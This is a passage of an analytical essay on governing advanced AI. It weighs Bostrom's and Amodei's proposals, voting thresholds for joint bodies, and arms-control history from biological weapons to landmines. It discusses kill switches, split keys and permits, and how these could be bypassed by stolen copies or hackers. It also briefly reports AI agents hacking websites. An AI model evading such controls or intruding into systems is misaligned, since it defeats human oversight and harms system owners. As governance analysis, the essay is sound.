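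The plan does little to prevent weaponisation. Bostrom expects the US government to want full access to the best systems. He compares AGI companies to Lockheed Martin and Boeing, which the government controls closely without owning. It is their main customer and can legally require them to put its orders first. Foreign shareholders would have little chance of stopping the government. If countries wanted stronger assurances, Bostrom would add arms control agreements.

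Recent experience suggests that a company cannot easily restrain its own government either. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to remove safeguards that the Pentagon objected to, and the government banned the company's products. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) says that US forces still used Anthropic's Claude model in strikes on Iran because it was already deeply embedded in their operations.

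Critics doubt that the United States could credibly promise to respect foreign owners, and they point out that China restricts foreign investment. Bostrom replies that this objection concerns whether governments will adopt the plan, not whether the plan is good, and that investors still trust the United States enough to buy its bonds. But bond purchases are weak evidence here, because a government repays its lenders partly so that it can borrow again, and one that controlled a superintelligence might never need foreign money.

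Others say the plan does too little about misuse or AI that escapes control. Bostrom answers that governments can add rules for both, though he accepts that a pause would need a different plan. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objects that the plan would reward company leaders and early investors for endangering everyone. Bostrom replies that governments do not now tax people for creating such risks, and that punishing them afterwards might be a mistake. He would accept higher taxes on their gains, but nothing close to 100%.

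An advantage of the plan is that much of it already exists. Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded when he wrote, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026.

### Amodei's proposals and the White House

Bostrom leaves the safety rules to governments. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for binding national rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published on November 30, outlines a possible law that would require companies to assess risks, accept outside tests and audits, and let independent evaluators work inside them. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and control the overall pace of the most advanced work.

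Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself and is delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. The shorter wait is understandable because a company that waits alone loses ground to competitors.

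Countries have the same problem. An American law would not slow Chinese companies, which the MIRI team thought could catch up in about six months if the United States stopped. Two 90-day waits could use up most of that lead, though American companies would still make some progress during them. Amodei would keep export controls on China and seek an agreement with it on safety, so even this plan needs some international cooperation. He rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. None of the five principles bans any military use.

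The proposals had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), acknowledges that critics accuse the company of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that serve its own interests. This accusation is a reason to examine the details, but it does not show that the rules would be bad. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled but could move once Democrats take control of Congress in January.

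President Trump is a major obstacle to international control of AI. In September he told the United Nations that the United States totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He promised instead to have the Department of Justice watch the technology. At the Shenzhen summit on November 19, he said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

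Reports of that speech differ on an important word. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) describes a warning against robust regulations. Only the first would leave room for a strong national law. He also said he would not allow anything that would "control and stifle" AI, which suggests his objection goes beyond international rules. But his administration does not oppose all oversight. Amodei notes that a White House accord with the industry supports steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

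### Nixon gives up biological weapons

A state can also renounce a weapon without waiting for anyone else. On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up the use of biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defence, such as vaccines. He asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972.

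Nixon could give up biological weapons because he still had nuclear ones. He reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would answer a germ attack with a nuclear one. Biological weapons were also hard to use in battle, since diseases take days to work and the wind can blow germs the wrong way. Advisers such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued that cheap weapons of mass destruction would mostly help countries weaker than the United States, so the United States gained from discouraging them.

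Nixon's restraint was limited. In the same announcement, he gave up biological weapons, which the army could most easily do without, but promised only not to use lethal chemical weapons first. The army kept a large stock of chemical weapons in case it needed to retaliate in kind.

Nobody outside the US government checked that it obeyed President Nixon's order to destroy its toxin weapons. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that someone at the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the order. The amount was tiny by military standards but enough to kill thousands of people. A rival country would have had no right to inspect the laboratory where the CIA kept it.

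### South Africa dismantles its bombs

South Africa went further in one respect, giving up nuclear weapons without a substitute. By 1989 its government had secretly built six bombs and was working on a seventh. F. W. de Klerk became president that September and soon decided to end the programme. Engineers took the bombs apart, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. De Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993.

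South Africa could safely disarm mainly because the threat had gone. The white government had feared an attack by Soviet-backed forces, including tens of thousands of Cuban troops in Angola. In an emergency, it planned to reveal its bombs to Western governments in the hope that they would step in. But Cuba agreed in December 1988 to withdraw its troops, and the Cold War was ending. The bombs were now hindering better relations with the rest of the world. Some people also suspect that de Klerk's government did not want a future black majority government to inherit them.

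Treaty inspectors were still needed to check that South Africa had disarmed. The country had destroyed many of its bomb designs and records before they arrived, so the IAEA had to compare the remaining uranium with years of production records. It found no sign that any was missing. South Africa kept the uranium from the bombs under IAEA safeguards, so it still had some of the means to make new ones.

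These two cases are encouraging, but the United States and China regard each other as rivals, and nuclear weapons might not be a reliable substitute for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could help a state find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or block the enemy's missiles. If nuclear deterrence survived such advances, a state could give up superintelligence at much less risk. States could more easily renounce a narrower use of AI that offers little advantage, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons.

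### Delay and mistakes

Sharing control takes time, and a government that needs its allies' consent to build or use a weapon can lose to a rival that can act alone. Bostrom compares fast progress in AI to a military campaign, in which commanders have to use their own judgment because events change too quickly for written rules. If AI also speeds up research on the next generation of AI, a delay of a few months could become a permanent disadvantage.

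The US Department of War (2026), the renamed Defense Department, officially adopted a version of this argument on January 9. In a strategy memorandum, Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend.

Hegseth wants the armed forces to have the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, and his memorandum includes testing and certification among the possible barriers. New contracts must allow "any lawful use", so companies cannot impose stricter limits of their own. The plans include AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

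The memorandum is about American bureaucracy and does not discuss international control, but a department that sees its own testing rules as possible barriers is unlikely to accept a foreign veto. The memorandum also gives no evidence for its comparison of the two risks. The comparison is plausible for software that manages supplies, where officials can correct a mistake and delay harms an army every day. It is much harder to defend for a system that could start a war or escape control.

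Ariga replies that fast deployment without firm safeguards may amplify errors. The Department of War intends to give leading AI models to all three million of its staff, so a flaw testers missed could appear across the armed forces at once. A 30-day deadline also leaves little time to learn from problems in civilian use. Hürriyet Daily News reports that OpenAI's agents have hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal.

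People also make worse decisions in a hurry. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought the plane was a fighter diving towards them. With more time, someone might have noticed that the ship's own computers showed it climbing.

A race can also lead officials to accept more danger. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton thought the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere was three in a million. They fear that governments racing for superintelligence might accept a chance of disaster above 10%.

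This reply supports caution more than any particular institution, because a national government can slow itself down. But it may not want to do so alone. Only 35 of the 85 countries at a 2026 summit on responsible military AI signed its voluntary declaration, and the United States and China were not among them. More than 60 had signed at each of the two earlier summits, according to Ariga.

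## Does shared decision-making make weaponisation less likely?

Decision friction is the delay and difficulty that arise when several independent parties must agree before a body can act. Supporters of consortia and alliances expect it to stop a joint body from building or using a weapon that one member would have built alone. This can happen only if the members judge independently and none can go ahead without the others. Hegseth's memorandum, by contrast, treats delay as a danger.

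### Five separate holders or one joint body

If five states each hold a technology separately, and each has a 20% chance of deciding to weaponise it over some period, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If a joint body holds the only copy and can weaponise it only by unanimous agreement, the chance falls to 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. The 20% is illustrative, since nobody has measured how likely a government is to weaponise advanced AI.

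Looser voting rules also make weaponisation less likely. MacAskill's consortium would need six of its nine founders to agree to a major decision. If each founder independently had a 20% chance of choosing to weaponise, the chance that six or more would agree to it is about 0.3%, compared with an 87% chance that at least one would build a weapon if the nine held the technology separately.

These low figures, like MacAskill and Hadshar's figure for would-be autocrats, assume independent decisions, but governments often react to the same events. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a shared crisis, such as news that a rival is about to deploy the weapon, and that each state agrees with probability 0.8 in a crisis and 0.2 otherwise. The chance that all five agree is then 0.1 × 0.8⁵ + 0.9 × 0.2⁵, or about 3%.

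| Who can decide to weaponise | Independent decisions | With a 10% chance of a shared crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five separate holders | 67% | 71% |
| Three of five in a joint body | 5.8% | 15% |
| Six of nine in a joint body | 0.3% | 9.4% |
| All five in a joint body | 0.03% | 3.3% |

The risk under unanimity is now about a hundred times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the crisis. Each state's average chance of favouring weaponisation has also risen slightly, to 26%, but that explains little of the change, because five states deciding independently at that rate would all agree only 0.12% of the time.

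The crisis weakens the six-of-nine rule more. Members then approve the weapon 91% of the time, so requiring a supermajority gives very little protection in the one situation where they are likely to want it. Joint control is still far better than separate holders at preventing weaponisation, because it blocks the weapon in ordinary times.

Repeated votes also weaken the protection that a unanimity requirement provides. If the 3.3% applied independently to each year, the chance of at least one unanimous decision within 20 years would be about 49%.

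MacAskill's choice of founders makes this problem worse. Five of the nine already share intelligence, so they would see the same warnings and might make the same mistake.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that having several independent holders of a technology is dangerous even if they all want what is best for everyone. When each can act alone on its own judgement, someone will act more often than is good for the group. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner valued the item more than everyone else did and so may have paid too much. Similarly, the first state to build a weapon is likely to be the one that most underestimates the harm.

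The 20% in the earlier example could come entirely from honest mistakes. Suppose a weapon would leave the world 0.84 units worse off, and five governments each estimate its effect with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that the weapon would do good, so there is again a 67% chance that at least one builds it. If the five average their estimates first, the standard deviation of the error falls to 1/√5, or about 0.45, and they make the wrong choice 3% of the time.

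Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage acting alone. Members of a group could follow it by deliberating together, by lowering their own estimates of an action's value, as a sensible bidder does at an auction, or by deferring to the group's judgement even when they disagree.

Pooling judgements blocks fewer good projects than giving every government a veto. Suppose the project would instead benefit the world by 0.84 units, perhaps by protecting people against engineered diseases. Governments that average their estimates would approve it 97% of the time, and a majority vote would approve it 94% of the time, but all five would agree only 33% of the time. Unanimity stops almost every harmful project, but also two thirds of the good ones. That loss may be acceptable when the decision is about a weapon that could kill millions, but it is too great for a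 consortium that also has to approve medical research. Such a consortium needs different rules for the two kinds of decision.

A forum post called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects the curse as a reason for restraint. Unilateral action has done some good, including in disarmament. Nixon gave up biological weapons and de Klerk gave up nuclear ones without waiting for anyone else to agree. But if either decision had turned out to be a mistake, a later government could have tried to reverse it, so the curse is a stronger reason to require agreement for building a weapon than for renouncing one.

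The paper assumes that states share goals, but a government that expects to benefit from a weapon may build it even if it knows the weapon is bad for the world. Better information would not change that government's mind, but another member's veto could stop it.

### What happens while nobody agrees

A veto makes every change harder, including a new ban. If a convention has 128 parties and each is independently 99% likely to accept a restriction, the chance that all of them accept is 0.99¹²⁸, about 28%. Each party would have to be about 99.5% likely to accept for that chance to reach 50%. Under a two-thirds rule, the restriction would almost certainly pass even if each party were only 80% likely to accept it.

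Disagreement among members therefore prolongs whatever happens without a decision. It makes weaponisation less likely when a joint body owns the only plant, because nobody builds the weapon until the members agree to. If each member has its own factories, disagreement makes weaponisation more likely, because the factories can keep working until the members agree on a ban.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

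The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, has five protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus. In September 2026 they agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). They met in Geneva for a week in November to discuss these weapons.

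Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol. The legal news service Jurist reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up 77% of its members, more than enough for a two-thirds vote.

Russia argued that existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. It objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates had to talk informally. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc adds that two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

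Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters gave up one phrase after another to keep the objectors in the talks. They replaced the planned protocol with an "instrument" that would have binding and non-binding parts. Under the draft at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants binding rules, and he relies partly on reports from a closed meeting, but the final text fits his account.

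The conference then agreed that a group of government experts would develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the talks, called this "a significant step forward" in a statement reprinted in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. A binding protocol remains possible, but the experts must also work by consensus, so any member can block one again.

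Meanwhile, every government can keep developing the weapons. Activists say armed drones that can strike targets independently are already in use in some conflicts (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

The conference failed because a group of arms producers had a clear interest in saying no, which is not why the imaginary one with 128 nearly certain votes failed. The group included the United States, Russia and Israel, according to the Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. A majority vote could have started treaty negotiations but could not have made these countries join the treaty. The American position is hard to reconcile with the pledge on human control that Bessent had announced the day before the conference ended. The US government may object less to the principle of human control than to being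 bound to it by treaty.

### How NATO chose its targets in Kosovo

NATO's 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 is better evidence about the use of weapons, because 19 governments had to work together during a war. NATO wanted to stop Yugoslav and Serbian forces from attacking ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, a province of Serbia.

The North Atlantic Council, in which members decide by consensus, authorised air strikes in October 1998 but delayed them to allow time for diplomacy. In January 1999 it gave Secretary General Javier Solana the power to order them, and he did so on March 23. Greek voters strongly opposed the war, and their government sent no combat aircraft, but it did not block the decision. A small ally that depends on the others for its defence may find it easier to stay out of an operation than to veto it.

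The plan's first phase covered air defences, the second added military targets in and around Kosovo, and the third added targets across the rest of the country, including Belgrade. The council approved the second phase within days but never formally approved the third. Solana and General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, widened the second phase instead, and the target list grew from 169 at the start of the campaign to more than 970 by the end.

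American staff proposed most of the targets. Lawyers and analysts reviewed them and estimated how many civilians each strike might kill. The most sensitive proposals, including those likely to cause many deaths or cut off services such as electricity, went to the leaders of the United States, Britain and France. France paid special attention to targets in Montenegro, whose government opposed the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević. Most smaller allies had little say over individual targets, so a difficult strike needed the consent of about three governments rather than all 19.

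These reviews prevented or delayed some attacks. President Jacques Chirac of France said afterwards that some of Belgrade's bridges were still standing because he had refused to let NATO bomb them. France's objection to an attack on the headquarters of Serbian state television delayed it from April 12 to April 23, when NATO bombed the building and killed 16 people.

The allies also never launched a ground invasion. Britain argued for preparing one, while Germany, Italy and Greece opposed it. But President Clinton had said on the first night that he did not intend to send troops to fight in Kosovo, so American reluctance might have prevented an invasion even without an allied veto.

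The United States, which supplied about 70% of the aircraft, kept some operations outside allied control. It planned missions by its stealth bombers and cruise missiles through a separate American channel. The French defence ministry later complained that the United States had conducted some operations outside NATO's procedures. On May 7 an American B-2 stealth bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had proposed the target, believing the building housed a Yugoslav arms agency. The separate channel meant fewer people could have noticed the mistake, though allied officials might have missed it too.

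Stopping the campaign was harder than slowing it down. The Greek and Italian governments called for pauses, but the bombing continued. Because the council's authorisation had no expiry date, governments that wanted to stop had to persuade the rest. Italy could have closed the air bases NATO was using on its territory, but it would have had to break openly with its allies.

A single government did stop one dangerous order after the bombing ended. On June 12 Russian troops reached the airport at Pristina, Kosovo's capital, before NATO did. Clark wanted to block the runways to keep out Russian reinforcements. The British commander on the ground, General Michael Jackson, refused and reportedly told Clark that he would not start the Third World War for him. The British government was able to back Jackson because each country kept the right to refuse orders for its own troops.

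Critics of war by committee argue that this caution helped Milošević. His forces drove more than 800,000 people out of Kosovo during the campaign, and the slow escalation gave them time to do it. Heavier bombing at the start might not have prevented this, because small groups of soldiers and police carried out many of the expulsions and were hard to hit from the air.

Friction between the allies in Kosovo affected NATO's choice and timing of targets more than its decision to fight. But the allies broadly shared an aim and used ordinary weapons. They might have refused more often if Clark had asked for something much worse.

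### Many consents to use, few to stop

Italy and Greece could not halt the bombing, but Britain could halt the move on the airport. This difference suggests that any body holding a dangerous technology should require many members to agree before using it, but only a few to stop its use. The technology would then go unused when members disagree.

A body could make operations easier to stop by granting permissions that expire. If six of nine members had to renew an operation every month, four could end it on their own by declining. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a similar principle for challenge inspections, which go ahead unless three quarters of its council votes to stop them.

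A rule that lets a few members call a stop can require more than one of them to agree. In the table below, nine members act independently. Each has a 50% chance of noticing a real danger in time, and a 5% chance each year of wanting a stop for a bad reason, such as a false alarm or an unrelated quarrel. These numbers are illustrative.

| Members needed to stop | Chance they stop a real danger | Chance of a needless stop in a year |
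|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8% | 37% |
| Three | 91% | 0.8% |
| Six | 25% | Close to zero |

A threshold of three members is the best choice on these numbers. Allowing any one member to stop the work would interrupt it about once every three years, and the others would soon look for a way around the switch. Requiring six would let three quarters of real dangers continue.

The proposals for AI differ a lot on this. MacAskill's kill switches fit the top row if each founder can use one alone. The plan for a coal and steel community for computing power, in which 30% of members could switch off the chips, is close to the middle row. Bostrom's Open Global Investment plan fits the bottom row, because two thirds of a group of countries would have to agree to shut down the American data centres. That threshold suits a safeguard against the US government seizing control, since most of the group might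 quickly recognise a seizure. It would work poorly against a subtler danger that only some members noticed.

Decisions are also faster when fewer members must consent. If each government takes a day on average to reply, and waiting times are exponentially distributed, three of nine members will have answered after about nine hours, six after about 24 hours, and all nine after about 68 hours. These times assume that every member eventually says yes.

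### Keys, split models and switches

Cryptography could enforce part of this rule. If decrypting an AI model took six of nine keys, as in MacAskill's plan, any four members could block it by withholding theirs. They could also destroy their keys, which would make the model permanently unusable if nobody had another copy.

But a key controls only when the model is unlocked. Six members might decrypt it for medical research, and the people running the data centre could then use it to plan cyberattacks or copy it for later. From then on, the six could use the model without the other three, and anyone with a copy could use it without any member's approval. The model would be safer if chips ran it only with a recent permit signed by six members, and stopped when the permit expired. The members could sign jointly without putting the full key together in one place. This would require hardware that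 a host government could not secretly modify, which is difficult when the chips are in that government's own territory.

Dividing the model itself is weaker than dividing a key. If the project cut the file of weights into nine pieces, any one holder could withhold a piece. But a state with the other eight might be able to retrain the missing part for much less than the cost of a new model, a weakness that secret sharing does not have.

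A kill switch is the most direct way to let a few members stop the work, but it acts only on machines connected to it, so it would not affect a stolen copy running elsewhere. Hackers could also trigger it, and an enemy would have a strong reason to try if members relied on the system for their defence. A switch that pauses the chips is therefore safer than one that destroys them, at least when restarting the system requires the same six-of-nine vote that first permitted its use.

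### Emergencies, bargains and members that act alone

An attack may leave no time to get many members' consent, so most governments would want an exception for emergencies. But in the shared-crisis example, nearly all the danger under unanimity came from the crisis, so a broad exception would remove the safeguard just when members were most likely to misuse the weapon.

A narrower exception could cover only decisions that add restrictions. For example, the director-general's emergency power in the MIRI draft treaty can only tighten the limits on AI training. Members could also approve certain defensive actions in advance, such as blocking a cyberattack on their own networks. Neither arrangement would satisfy an alliance that relies on the threat of quick retaliation. NATO nuclear sharing avoids this problem only because the American president can act without the allies.

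A member can also buy other members' votes. Suppose one member of a nine-member body wants the weapon and needs five others to agree. If each of the other eight has an independent 20% chance of agreeing, the member has a 1% chance of getting enough votes. If it can buy three votes with aid, trade or promises of protection, it needs only two of the remaining five, and its chance rises to 26%. Such pressure is familiar at the United Nations. When Yemen voted in 1990 against authorising force to remove Iraq from Kuwait, an American diplomat reportedly told Yemen's ambassador that this was the most expensive vote he would ever cast. The United States then cut most of its aid to Yemen.

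Unanimity makes buying votes more expensive, because the buyer has to win over every opponent, including the most stubborn. But if ordinary business also requires unanimity, any member can demand payment for its consent, which is another reason to require unanimity only for military use.

No committee can approve every action, so members would have to vote on categories of use and delegate individual decisions. NATO flew more than 10,000 strike missions over Yugoslavia, or about 130 a day, and an AI system could make far more decisions than that in a minute. The expansion of the second phase in Kosovo showed that officials can broaden a category considerably without asking for a new vote. A permission would be harder to broaden if it listed forbidden uses, capped computing power and expired on a fixed date.

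None of these rules restrains a member that can act alone, as the United States did with its stealth bombers. Suppose each of five members has a 10% chance of keeping a secret programme and, as before, a 20% chance of wanting the weapon. The chance that at least one member both keeps a secret programme and wants the weapon is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. The true figure would probably be higher, since a government that hides a programme is more likely to want the weapon. Even 9.6% is about 300 times the risk of a unanimous decision by independent members, and higher than the 5.8% under a simple majority. A joint body would therefore gain more from finding secret programmes than from replacing majority votes with unanimity.

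## Have major powers kept promises to give up useful weapons?

A government has reason to risk a secret programme only if it still wants the weapon it promised to give up. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology they had no substitute for. Smaller states have made such promises, but they could usually rely on a major power to protect them.

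For a counterexample, a major power would have to stop developing and deploying a weapon that its armed forces valued, at a time when nothing else in its arsenal could do the same job. It would also have to keep its promise when relations with its rivals got worse.

The claim that major powers don't give up useful weapons is hard to refute, partly because people can always say afterwards that a weapon a government gave up can't have been very useful. A fair test has to be based on what officials said and did about the weapon before giving it up. There are also few real tests, because the leading powers have had nuclear weapons for most of the past 80 years, and these can replace almost any other weapon of mass destruction.

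### Why states banned biological weapons without inspections

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development of germ weapons, in 1972. But these weapons seem to have been of limited use to them. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote British analysts who thought germ weapons had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". An epidemic could also spread to the side that started it.

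The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. The negotiators didn't believe inspections could work, but they signed anyway because they didn't expect a violation to threaten their security. An American memorandum from the mid-1970s, published by the U.S. State Department, defends this approach on the grounds that the strictness of verification should depend on how useful the weapon is and how much a violation would endanger the United States.

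This makes sense if every government thinks the weapon is nearly useless. The Soviet government had decided otherwise before it signed.

### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since about 1928. It decided to build a much larger programme between 1969 and 1971, around the time Nixon ended the American one, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). A secret order in 1971 set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that used genetic engineering to make germs better suited to war. The projects code-named Ferment were aimed at people, and those code-named Ekology were aimed at crops and livestock.

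Zilinskas describes several motives. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and an influential scientist, Yuri Ovchinnikov, won support for genetic engineering by stressing its military uses. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, wanted to save it from critics in the defence ministry. The army also feared a border war with China, in which nuclear weapons might have been a clumsy and politically damaging way to stop large numbers of troops.

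Many Soviet officials also doubted that the United States had stopped, and Soviet inspectors could not check. Four of the officials toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, but the group's leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet scientists that American research was continuing in secret.

Zilinskas had to infer some of these motives because Russia still keeps the documents secret. If his account is right, it suggests that having a substitute is not enough to make a major power keep its promise, because Smirnov's critics argued unsuccessfully that nuclear weapons made germ weapons unnecessary.

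In 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory, and killed at least 68 people, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected a violation but could not prove it.

Much stronger evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses internal Soviet documents to describe what followed. President George H. W. Bush met Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that December but did not mention the programme. The American and British ambassadors protested in May 1990. In August, Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze prepared to tell his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." Western experts visited some of the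 sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious.

President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed and ordered it to stop. Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have since claimed that it was purely defensive. The programme had continued for about 20 years after the Soviet Union signed the ban on such weapons, and a defector had revealed more about it than other countries had learned in a decade of suspicion.

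### The attempt to add inspections

In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol that would require states to declare certain laboratories and let inspectors visit them. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft on July 25, 2001, and said no changes could save it. His speech appears in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

Mahley argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention was a poor model for biological inspections. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so the plants that make them are few and fairly easy to recognize. But almost any sizeable biology laboratory could do weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Inspectors would visit a small sample, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. Mahley said even the most intrusive inspections physically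 possible would not produce reliable information but might expose trade secrets and research on defences against germ weapons.

This is a strong argument that the protocol could not prove compliance, but a weaker one for having no inspections, because in Gan's game inspectors can deter cheating even if they miss most of it. The United States also had more to hide than other members, since it had the largest declared biodefence programme.

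Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the talks collapsed after Mahley's speech. The talks might have failed anyway, because some delegations wanted members to abolish their separate export controls on biological technology.

Members are still discussing the problem in a working group, which is meant to make recommendations on verification and six other subjects, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*. The group ended its December 2025 session without agreeing on a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). It has scheduled more talks for December 7 to 11, 2026, before a review conference in 2027.

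### Missile defences, missiles and warheads

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to defending two sites each against missiles, and in 1974 they cut the limit to one. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that neither side gave up much, because the defences of the time could not have stopped a large attack. The United States switched off its only site in 1976, within months of completing it. The United States left the treaty in 2002, after defences had improved and North Korea had begun testing long-range missiles.

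The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty probably held back a weapon that a major power wanted, for a few years. It banned developing missile defences based at sea, in the air or in space, and some American officials badly wanted these in the 1980s. President Reagan's administration claimed that the treaty allowed it to test space-based defences, but Congress objected and the tests stayed within the stricter reading of the treaty. However, both sides could still protect themselves by threatening to retaliate, and nobody knew whether space-based defences would work.

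The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went further in destroying working weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. But they kept missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft that could hit many of the same targets. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. By then it also wanted such missiles in Asia, because China had never joined the treaty and had built many of its own.

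Treaties on long-range nuclear weapons limited their number but did not require either side to give them up. START I, signed in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, and New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. These large reductions mostly removed surplus warheads. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that once each side could retaliate after any attack, additional warheads added little to its security.

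Inspections under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, stopped years before the treaty's limits expired. The two governments extended the treaty in 2021 for five years without conditions, although some experts wanted a shorter extension tied to talks on other weapons, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. Inspections had stopped during the Covid pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the limits, but neither could inspect the other's missiles to make sure. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, with no successor in place.

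An older agreement, the Washington treaty of 1922, may come closer to refuting the claim. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships, which most admirals considered the decisive weapon at sea. They scrapped ships and largely stopped building new battleships for more than a decade. No other ship could fully replace a battleship at the time, though the navies soon competed in cruisers instead. However, the treaty capped the number and size of battleships without ending their development, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Emery-Xu and colleagues are therefore right that there is no clear counterexample, although major powers have sometimes limited weapons they valued.

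### Landmines after the invasion of Ukraine

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 shows what can happen when a threat returns. Its members promised never to use, make or keep anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China did not join, but most of Europe did. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, governments near Russia began to think they might need mines to slow an invading army. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension, and a withdrawal by a country at war does not take effect until the war ends.

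None of the five countries that left is a major power. All five belong to NATO, so they had an American guarantee as well as their own armies, but that does not seem to have been enough, and they still wanted the weapon back. Norway, which also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, chose to stay in the treaty, so the threat made leaving more attractive but not inevitable.

The countries that left the treaty gave the required six months' notice. That is enough warning for a weapon such as a landmine, which cannot decide a war by itself, but it would be much less reassuring for a weapon that a state could finish building and use in that time.

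### Inspections that reveal too much

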